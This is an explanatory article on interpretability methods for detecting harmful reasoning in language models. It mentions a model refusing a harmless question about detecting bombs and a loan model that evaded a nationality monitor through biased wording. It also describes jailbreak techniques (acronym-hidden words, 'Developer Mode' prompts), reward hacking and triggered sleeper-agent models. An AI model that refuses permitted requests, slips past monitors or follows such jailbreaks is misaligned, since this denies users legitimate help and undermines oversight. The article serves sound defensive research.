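# Using interpretability tools to detect harmful reasoning caused by jailbreaks or flawed rewards in language models

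## Harmful reasoning inside a model, and the tools that read it

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn in training and why they behave as they do. Its mechanistic branch examines a network's internal computations as well as its outputs. AI safety researchers hope this will expose dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. One use is detecting harmful reasoning in language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Investigators use the numbers a model computes while producing an answer to try to tell whether the answer will be harmful or deceptive, and why.

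The usual alternative is behavioural testing, which involves sending the model many prompts and grading the replies. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard such testing as fast, cheap and essential, but point out that good results on a finite set of tests do not establish which mechanism produced them.

Between 2016 and 2019, language-processing researchers made wide use of simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers to test whether networks had learned grammar. By mid-2024, methods that break those numbers into nameable parts had been applied to billion-parameter models. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a way to trace how such parts combine on a single prompt, and two months later it released software that does this for models whose weights anyone can download. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing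 circuit tracing tools* (2025), the resulting diagrams "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps.

### Two causes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, in which the prompt hid a dangerous word in the initials of harmless ones. A jailbreak changes the input but not the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so an investigator can run the plain request as a control, watch the model refuse, and compare the two runs. The control is imperfect because a jailbreak usually also differs from the plain request in length, style and vocabulary, and any of these can change the values the model computes internally without having anything to do with harm.

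A flawed reward acts earlier than a jailbreak, during training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring system scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scoring system is often a reward model, a second network used in place of human judgement. If it scores answers too highly for some irrelevant trait, training strengthens that trait. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

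A flawed reward changes the model's weights, so changing the prompt doesn't remove the cause of the harmful reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model trained to please a biased reward model, and found that internal patterns related to the biases were consistently active on prompts in the Human/Assistant chat format, and so in nearly every conversation. Investigators therefore have no unaffected prompt to use for comparison, and need a different model, such as a copy saved before the suspect training. Barez and colleagues call such comparisons model diffing, and warn that a model's internal patterns drift during training anyway, so a difference between two copies may not come from the flawed reward.

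Jailbreaks and flawed rewards also call for different kinds of detectors. A jailbreak detector should flag only jailbroken conversations. A pattern that is active in every conversation can't distinguish jailbroken conversations from others, though it may be an important finding about the model.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, built from a stack of layers that update these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which processes information within each position. If h is the list for one token, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer computes

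h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where the attention part also draws on the lists of earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Because each part adds its result to h and does not overwrite it, researchers picture h as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. That picture is the reason it makes sense to tap the channel halfway up the stack and ask what it contains.

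A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. A single pass can include intermediate steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of an intermediate "Texas" step that the model never writes down. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out as text before or within its answer. Each written token becomes input to the next forward pass, so the text can help produce the answer, but it can also misdescribe the computation behind the answer. Here, "reasoning" means intermediate steps that affect the output, wherever they occur, and doesn't imply experience or understanding.

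### Probes and directions

The simplest reading tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations at a chosen layer and token:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation in h. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimate of the probability that the property is present.

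Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and a probe for harmful requests had weights w = (1.5, −1) and bias b = −1. A request with activations h = (2, 1) gives w·h = 3 − 1 = 2. Adding b gives 1, so the probability p that the probe assigns to "harmful" is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. A request with h = (0.5, 1) gives 0.75 − 1 − 1 = −1.25, so p is about 0.22. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe flags only the first request. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the arithmetic is the same.

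The weights come from labelled examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) follows a typical procedure. The researchers collected honest and deceptive responses, recorded the activations at the last token of each response, and fitted a separate probe at every layer of four models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They chose the last token because by then the response is complete and is already either honest or deceptive.

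A still cheaper method skips the fitting and subtracts averages. If m₁ is the mean of the activations on harmful prompts and m₀ the mean on harmless ones, the difference-of-means direction is

w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The score of a new prompt is w·h, or how far its activations lie along that arrow. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed such directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small open models, and they separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones very well.

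His measurements suggest that the harm direction he found in each model is not the only one. He took activations from the same layer in two ways, once as the maximum over the tokens of the request and once at the last token after the instruction. The two resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean nothing in common, yet each still worked well on activations collected the other way. A probe finds a direction that works for one way of collecting activations, and other directions may work as well.

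### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

A probe detects only the concepts its builder labeled. Probes work for jailbreaks, since anyone can collect examples of harmful requests, but they are much less useful for detecting an objective that nobody suspects. Examining individual neurons does not help much either, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

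A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover those directions without labels. It rewrites h as a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = f(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz

E and D are learned tables of numbers, c is a learned list of constants, and f is a simple function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, a pattern that tends to appear with one recognisable concept, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts E, c and D over a great many activations to minimise

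‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty also shrinks features that are present. Several newer versions avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

A person or another language model must then read the passages on which each feature is strongest and write a label for it, such as "dangerous weapon requests". The label can be wrong or too narrow. Different sets of features may also rebuild the activations equally well, so Barez and colleagues advise treating any one set as a valid approximation rather than as the model's true parts.

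A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse list to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP does and not just what the channel holds. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The full set of features can therefore substitute for the model's MLPs.

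An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's computation for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its arrows show the strength of each direct influence. Error nodes represent the part of the computation that the features do not capture. The graph treats the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

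### Steering and inhibition

Probes and SAEs only read a model's activations. An attribution graph describes influences within the stand-in network, but the original model may work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses. To find out whether a feature matters to the original model, researchers have to change the feature in that model and observe the effect.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

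h̃ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In inhibition, the experimenter weakens a feature by turning it down, off, or to a negative value, then observes the output. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model's answer depends on an internal representation of the state.

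One can also delete a probe's direction altogether, by subtracting from h whatever part of it lies along w:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example, w·h is 2 and ‖w‖² is 3.25, so h = (2, 1) becomes roughly (1.08, 1.62). The probe's w·h is now zero, and p falls from 0.73 to 0.27, the value it now takes for every request. If the model's answer changes too, the deleted information probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the information may still matter, since models often hold the same information in several places.

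Barez and colleagues suggest checking a feature for necessity (removing it makes the behaviour disappear), sufficiency (activating it alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (the intervention changes what the label would predict and little else). Specificity is easy to neglect, but a strong push along one direction can disturb many features at once and produce the hoped-for behaviour by an unintended route. A successful steering experiment is therefore evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not a full explanation of it.

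### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each case and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

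The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags at a given threshold. Because harmful cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Even if it also catches 80 of the harmful ones, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct.

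A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs with the threshold set for 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, so false alarms accumulate over a run. Errors are surely not fully independent, but if they were, a 1% rate would give at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless 50-turn runs. Llorente-Saguer found a similar gap in a publicly used 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms. The catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore a better basis for judging a detector, and a report that gives only the AUROC is reason for suspicion.

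### Four things that "detection" can mean

Researchers who report detecting harmful reasoning may be claiming that the model represents a concept, that the concept causes the output, that the model is pursuing a harmful aim, or that their signal will detect new cases. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

The usual evidence that a model represents a concept is a probe that succeeds on examples it was not fitted to. This evidence needs controls, because the probe may be detecting something else. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in his main dataset all ended with a full stop, while the harmless ones mostly did not. Had he left the punctuation in, a detector of full stops would have separated them almost perfectly. One good control is a classifier given only the words. On the smallest Gemma 3 model in *Pressure-Testing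 Deception Probes in LLMs*, the activation probe beat such a classifier by 0.442, so the wording alone does not explain its success. Another control is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how well it does. Simple probes are also safer. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network itself never uses. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

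Even a well-controlled probe can support a weaker conclusion than it seems to. *AgentDecept* ran transcripts of agents built on Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that second model's activations. The result shows that a model reading the transcript represents the falsification in it, but not what happened inside Gemini when the agents were running.

Showing that **the concept causes the output** requires an intervention, with checks for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The conclusion applies only to the cases tested. The Sacramento experiment is convincing about one sentence on state capitals, but showing that the model generally answers such questions in two steps would require repeating the experiment on many others.

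The hardest claim to establish is that **the model is pursuing a harmful aim**. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, and argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as such. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice misleads her, but it is probably executing a trained response without trying to make her believe something false.

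Their example of a loan-assessment model is closer to real-world use. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have learned a critical tone without planning to hide anything, and its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

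Smith and colleagues recommend counterfactual tests to tell the two apart. In these tests, researchers change what the model has reason to believe, for instance about who will read the summary, and check whether its behavior changes as it would if the model had a plan. They caution that a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions, and that some prompts appear to change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. They think that attributing aims to present models is difficult at best, and that at worst there is no determinate answer about what those aims are.

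This matters most to someone who suspects that a flawed reward has taught a model an objective, because that objective is what they are investigating. It matters little for stopping jailbreaks, since bomb instructions are dangerous whatever the model was "trying" to do.

**The signal will identify new cases.** The evidence for this claim is the detector's performance on data that wasn't used to build it or to choose its layer and threshold. Llorente-Saguer fitted his directions on one pair of datasets and tested them on three other sources of harmful prompts and one source of harmless prompts that look harmful. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* varied the style instead, using honest and deceptive answers rewritten in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic.

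Changing the model can damage a detector as much as changing the text. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base version of Gemma 3, before its training as an assistant, and applied it to the assistant version. The AUROC fell by only 0.057, but the catch rate at 1% false alarms dropped from 75% to 17.5%.

A detector can pass this kind of test with no causal evidence behind it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters built their detector without using examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour. They took pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other. The resulting direction picked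 out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. But Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone strategically or just responding to a cue. If it is just responding to a cue, the result gives little reason to expect the same detector to work on a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training.

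## Tracing one jailbreak step by step

A detector's score can show that a conversation is probably harmful, but not why the model complied. To learn how one prompt got past a model's refusal training, an investigator has to trace the computation from the prompt to a specific word in the answer. The acronym jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example because Anthropic described both the attack and a nearly identical one that failed.

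### From an output token to a tested hypothesis

An attribution graph explains one output token, so the investigator starts by choosing one. Claude 3.5 Haiku very often begins a refusal with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues used that first "I" as a stand-in for the start of the refusal. When the model starts to comply and then refuses, one graph is not enough, so they traced several tokens of such a reply, including points where the model could have switched to refusing but didn't.

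Software then builds the graph from error nodes and the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million features in the Haiku study. The method freezes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the model's internal rescaling. With those fixed, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt, summed over every direct route. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active only if that total passes a threshold. Suppose a "dangerous request" feature has a threshold of 4. A "bomb" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and a "make" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3. Their total of 5 activates the feature, but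 neither contribution would be enough alone.

Error nodes have no arrows leading into them. If the trail runs back to an error node, it stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues report that roughly a hundred features are active at each token, and that even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Their pruning step keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the chosen output, directly or indirectly. At the default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the investigator labels the important features and groups those with related meanings and similar roles. Labelling and grouping depend heavily on judgement. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust either to fit the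 results.

The grouped graph suggests a hypothesis, for example that "bomb" and "make" jointly activate a feature for dangerous requests, which then promotes a refusal. To test it, the investigator inhibits or activates a group of features in the original model and checks whether the downstream groups and the model's answer change as the graph predicts. The stand-in network's exact match with the original model's output on this prompt does not confirm the hypothesis, because the error nodes and frozen attention patterns guarantee that match.

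Some of these checks are less informative than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer. The direct effects on features before that layer therefore match the graph by construction. They rely most on what the model writes after the intervention, since the method doesn't guarantee that this will match the graph.

The whole process is fairly quick when it works. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, though the interventions can take longer.

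### How the hidden word got past refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when asked directly how to make a bomb, and Lindsey and colleagues traced why the refusal began with "I". The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Combined with "make", these activated "making a bomb" features, which then activated features for dangerous weapon requests. Those features, together with features for the Human/Assistant chat format, activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I" more likely as the first word.

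The attack replaced the word "bomb" with four harmless words. It told the model to put their first letters together, explain how to make the result, and answer immediately. The model wrote "BOMB" and one sentence of explanation, then wrote "However" and declined to give details. The jailbreak only partly worked, which makes it more useful to study because the model first fails to refuse and then refuses in the same reply.

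The graph for "BOMB" suggests that the model wrote the hidden word without first decoding it. Features for the word "Babies" combined with features for taking initials to promote an output beginning with B, and similar pairs promoted the other letters in parallel. Each pair separately affected the next token's probabilities, and their combined effect produced "BOMB". Lindsey and colleagues found no place where the letters came together into a representation of a bomb, so there was no such representation to activate the harmful-request features. The model nearly always got "BOM" right, but had around a 10% chance of ending with something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH".

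Letter-by-letter assembly also happens outside attacks. Ameisen and colleagues traced an 18-layer model as it completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and found the same kind of features, each promoting one word's first letter in the correct position.

The claim that the model did not represent the word's meaning is based on not finding such a representation. A transcoder can miss a feature, and the error nodes might contain what it missed. The later parts of the reply provide better evidence because the researchers could intervene there.

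Once the model had written "BOMB", the word was part of its input and no longer had to be decoded, but the model still didn't refuse. In the attribution graphs, the next few tokens, "make a bomb", came mainly from copying and grammar, with no strong path toward refusal. These graphs show only active features, so they could not explain why the refusal features had stayed largely inactive. Lindsey and colleagues searched the activations on the "BOMB" token directly for features related to harm or refusal. They found two plausible candidates, which reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activations on the plain request.

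Their explanation is that the model had represented the topic (a bomb) and the type of request (instructions for something), but had not connected the two. The "make a bomb" features were inactive on "BOMB" and became active a few tokens later, when the model wrote "To make a bomb".

To test this, they activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the "BOMB" token, at 10 times the value it later reached on its own. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. For comparison, they activated features that respond to the word "bomb" in general. No strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome, although its probability rose from almost nothing to 6%. This suggests that the model had been missing the specific idea of making a bomb, since a stronger signal for the topic was not enough.

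Ten times the later value is a very strong intervention, though. The experiment is good evidence that this feature can trigger a refusal, but weaker evidence that its absence fully explains why the model did not refuse. The refusal also appeared only when the researchers let the attention patterns change in response to the intervention, so part of the effect depended on those patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

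### Refusing or finishing the sentence

Both "making a bomb" features, which had been missing, were active once the model had written "To make a bomb." On the word "bomb" in that phrase, they were at roughly 80% of their level on the plain request, but the model kept complying.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies in the model at this point, to refuse the harmful request and to finish the explanation it had begun. Finishing was more likely, but not overwhelmingly so at first. Right after the opening phrase, the model had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and then refusing, and slight changes to the attack prompt made refusal at this stage highly likely. One word later, about 30% of completions still mentioned dangerous materials only in general terms and declined to be specific.

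After the first specific ingredient, the model lost nearly all of that flexibility. The researchers examined each plausible alternative token at each position and found that the model almost always continued the list until it reached a comma or a full stop. Refusing mid-list would have been ungrammatical, and the model's training to produce well-formed text seems to have outweighed its training to refuse.

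The full stop ended that constraint. In the graph for "However", the harmful-request features and "new sentence" features, which respond to punctuation such as full stops, together promoted the word. A second group of refusal features made "However" less likely and "I", the opening of a direct refusal, more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues then set the "new sentence" features to zero. When they froze the attention patterns, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly, but it continued to comply when they let the patterns change. The sentence boundary evidently mattered for starting the refusal, but it acted mainly through attention, and the graph did not contain the important link.

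The most specific harm-related signals were faint on "BOMB" but close to full strength a few tokens later, before the model named any ingredient. A monitor trying to catch this attack from activations would have needed to read the reply as well as the prompt, because the prompt alone gave little evidence of harm.

### A failed jailbreak with a different cause

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a variant of the attack that failed. The prompt gave the letters B O M B with spaces between them and asked the model to put them together, but otherwise resembled the successful attack. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The researchers had expected the disguise to move the model closer to complying, but not far enough, and had planned to use this intermediate case as a baseline for the successful attack.

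The graph for the opening "I" showed a familiar path in which the letters combined into the concept of a bomb, the bomb features activated harmful-request features, and these promoted the refusal. But the researchers found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence. This was hard to reconcile with their account of the successful attack, in which the model refused only after it had connected "bomb" with "make".

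Replacing "make" with "detect" changed little, as expected if "make" had little influence. The model still refused to explain how to detect a B O M B, a harmless request, and said it did not provide advice about "creating" explosives. It answered the same question when "bomb" was written normally or hidden in the four-word acronym. Spelling the word out had made the model more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did, which the researchers confirmed by testing its behaviour without examining its internals.

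They also traced the word "creating", since nobody had asked the model to create anything. In the graph, the bomb concept and the refusal features together promoted the name of something the model would refuse to do. Suppressing the "say 'bomb'" features cut the "say 'making'" features to 1% of their original activation, and the model instead declined to provide advice about identifying or detecting particular people or groups. Suppressing the refusal features removed the "say 'making'" signal, and the sentence then ended with "bomb detection", an accurate description of the request. Once the reply had begun "I do not provide", it had to continue with something the model would refuse to do, much as the earlier reply had to continue with the rest of its list. Anyone who read only the refusal would have concluded that the model had recognised a request to build a bomb.

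The researchers could not tell from the graph why the model refused in the first place. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the plain question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. When they set that feature aside and traced back from the early harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks the model learned in training to refuse, but they found no direct evidence, such as a feature for disguised text.

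The same investigation showed that feature labels can mislead. In the published displays, which draw their example passages from an open-source dataset, some features in the graph looked as if they were specifically about making bombs. The researchers had labelled these features using other data, and they wrote new prompts to check. One feature responded more strongly to a question about what "a bomb" means in slang than to "How to make a bomb", and also responded to bomb emojis and to usernames containing the word. Someone who trusted the displays would have found "making a bomb" in this graph and concluded that the model refused for the usual reason. A quick check before basing an argument on a label is to write a dozen varied prompts, including harmless ones on the same topic, and see which of them activate the feature.

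### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate over many kinds of prompts, so it is not a success rate for jailbreaks. They chose their published examples from the successes and describe them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least one case. They say that even in these examples, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

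The missing attention patterns are a serious gap in this case because the proposed failure is that attention did not bring the bomb and the request for instructions together in time. The recovery at the end of the sentence also depended on attention. A graph with frozen attention patterns can show what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved or failed to move. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add those explanations to attribution graphs.

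Another difficulty is that the graph omits features that never became active, while investigators of a jailbreak usually want to know why a refusal didn't happen. Lindsey and colleagues worked around this by comparing the jailbreak with a prompt that activated the refusal features. Without such a prompt, they would not have known which features to look for.

These gaps also limit what we can conclude when the method finds no problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

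### Tracing jailbreaks in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so later work uses smaller models with public weights. *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, from the AI agent security group Zenity Labs, includes a successful jailbreak of Gemma 2 2B. The user asks for an email that would trick someone into giving up a password, and the model writes it after an initial refusal in the conversation. The attribution graph contained quite a few features related to cybersecurity and illegal activity, even though the model complied.

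Zenity Labs suggests that such features might be worth monitoring. That is plausible, but the conversation was openly about stealing a password, so features for that topic would probably be active whatever the model did. Their usefulness depends on how often they also activate in legitimate conversations about security, which a single graph can't show.

Zenity Labs' *Appendix* to that post describes an attempt to trace a longer chain in Qwen3-1.7B, which had partly complied with a request for help with a cyberattack. The conversation included an earlier refusal beginning with "I". The traced path ran from that word through a group of "I" features to a "bridge" feature that nobody could interpret, then to several late features, and finally to the "I" that opened the new reply. Doubling the bridge feature's activation produced a strong refusal. Strengthening the "I" group near the start of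 the chain only added disclaimers, and strengthening it further produced gibberish.

Much of the bridge feature's input came from error nodes, and Zenity Labs acknowledge that the feature might only correlate with the true path. The graph had a replacement score of 0.28, which means that roughly 28% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through features. The rest passed through at least one error node.

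Another example in the appendix uses a better target. The token "I" is ambiguous because it can open a refusal or a helpful reply ("I understand..."), so the target here was the difference between the model's preference for "Certainly" and its preference for "I". The model had refused a request for a phishing email. Reversing the sign of a "say I" feature lowered the probability of "I" from 91.8% to 6.2% and raised "Certainly" to 59%, and the model then complied. That result is nearly a tautology, because the feature's main effect is to promote the word "I". Reversing a "regret" feature further back in the chain also produced compliance, which is more informative.

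Two other features, one for disclaimers and copyright and one that the author loosely labelled "declare", had no visible effect when reversed separately. But reversing them together turned the refusal into compliance, so an investigator who tested features only one at a time would have wrongly dismissed both.

The model had complied without any intervention when the same request included a few extra words about formatting. The graph linked those words to features for lists and bullet points. Suppressing those features did not restore the refusal, so the tracing did not explain why the extra words made the model comply.

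### Comparing graphs across thirty attacks

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to generalize beyond single examples. They paired 30 attack prompts with harmless prompts, built a graph for each prompt, and asked which differences between the paired graphs were associated with a successful attack. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded against the model they used, Llama-2-7B-chat, which was released in 2023.

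They measured how far the two graphs differed overall, how many features the attack suppressed, how many it added, and how much it "rerouted" the computation. To calculate rerouting, they took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and multiplied the arrow weights along each path to get its strength A. They then computed the average relative change:

R = |A(attack) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

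Only rerouting correlated significantly with success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). Among the 11 attacks that drifted from a harmless topic to a harmful one, every success scored at least 0.88 and every failure at most 0.67. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route the computation around a model's safety mechanisms rather than simply switching them off.

The evidence does not support a claim this strong. There were only four successes, so one different outcome could change the correlation a great deal. The main graphs covered only layers 0 to 5. When the researchers extended them to layers 0 to 15 on the same prompts, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant, and the new rerouting scores were essentially unrelated to the old ones. They blame poor transcoders in the added layers and maintain that the original result came from a high-fidelity part of the network.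 But in their table of transcoder quality, the features explained only 21% of the variance at layer 3 and 44% at layer 5, both of which were in the original analysis.

Wagle and colleagues also ran 500 pairs in which the harmless and harmful prompts had unrelated topics. The rerouting score was zero for all of them because the two graphs in each pair had no shared paths to compare. They rightly take this to mean that the measure doesn't apply to these pairs, not that the attacks left the computation unchanged.

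The way they built the graphs raises further doubts. Each arrow connects features at the same token position, so the graphs cannot show an early word in the prompt influencing a later one, the kind of connection that mattered in the acronym case. When the researchers removed the error nodes, the stand-in network's predictions bore almost no relation to the model's. They take this as proof that error nodes are necessary, but it also means that the named features captured too little of the computation to reproduce it. The comparison prompts were harmless, so the study lacks the most useful control, a plain harmful request that the model refuses. A high rerouting score might therefore reflect a larger change in the prompt's topic.

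In each of the four successful attacks, the researchers switched off the three most active new features, but this also failed to make the model refuse. Those three features accounted for about 15% of the new activation, so the effect may have been spread over many others. Wagle and colleagues concede that they may also have been the wrong features, since a very active feature can have little influence on the output. The researchers had no causal evidence for their account of rerouting because they intervened only on features, not on paths.

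### Finding the smallest change that restores refusal

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) intervene on features directly, without building a graph. In their method, LOCA, they take a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets it answered, and look for the fewest feature changes that make the jailbreak fail.

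The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first stretches or shortens the plain request until each token in the jailbreak has a partner. It then estimates, for every token and every SAE feature direction v, how much copying the plain request's value along v would help:

d = (g·v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak)·v)

The vector g measures how fast the gap between the two next-token predictions changes as the jailbreak's activations change, and the second factor is the size of the proposed change. The change with the most negative d is expected to reduce the gap most. LOCA makes only that change, reruns the rest of the model, recalculates all the estimates and repeats. Recalculating accounts for interactions like the one between Zenity Labs' paired features, which would be missed if the changes were ranked only once at the start.

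Kumar and Ahuja tested this on successful attacks from a collection covering 35 jailbreak methods. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of about six changes was enough, while two earlier methods generally failed even with 20. The larger Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and only interventions from layer 36 onward worked reliably.

In one example, a prompt that told the Llama model to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" got it to give instructions for acquiring illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the token where the assistant's turn begins. The other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack worked both by suppressing a signal of harm and by making the request resemble ordinary programming.

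That reading is reasonable at layer 11, but the same case is harder to explain at layer 3. There, LOCA needed five changes, and the one that finally made the model refuse strengthened a feature labeled "harmless questions". The researchers suspect that they misread the feature. The labels are again the weak point, because the intervention can work even when the explanation built on it is wrong.

LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the first output token matches the first token of the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja report cases where this shortcut fails, and the acronym jailbreak shows how much a reply can change after its first token. A successful patch shows that the change was enough to produce a refusal on that prompt. Other small sets of changes might do the same, so the patch doesn't prove that the attacker's prompt exploited these two features.

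### One mechanism or several

The traced cases differ. In the acronym jailbreak, the model had not connected the bomb with the request, and the specific harm-related features stayed weak until it had begun to answer. In Zenity Labs' Gemma example, features for illegal activity were active, but the model still complied. Kumar and Ahuja cite Zou and colleagues, who found that the model's activations represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja expect the explanation for a jailbreak's success to vary with the attack and the type of harm, so they look for a separate explanation for each prompt.

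In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, however, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a direction in activation space from one class of jailbreaks and found that steering with it made other classes less effective too. They suggest that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms.

Both findings could be right if jailbreaks differ early in the computation but affect the same later stage. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence for a shared stage. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that were strongly connected to one another and consistently influential when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. An attack could keep those features weak by hiding the topic or by making the request look harmless, and steering at that stage could counter both kinds of attack. However, none of these studies traced a large set of different jailbreaks in one model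 with one method, so this is a guess about how the results fit together.

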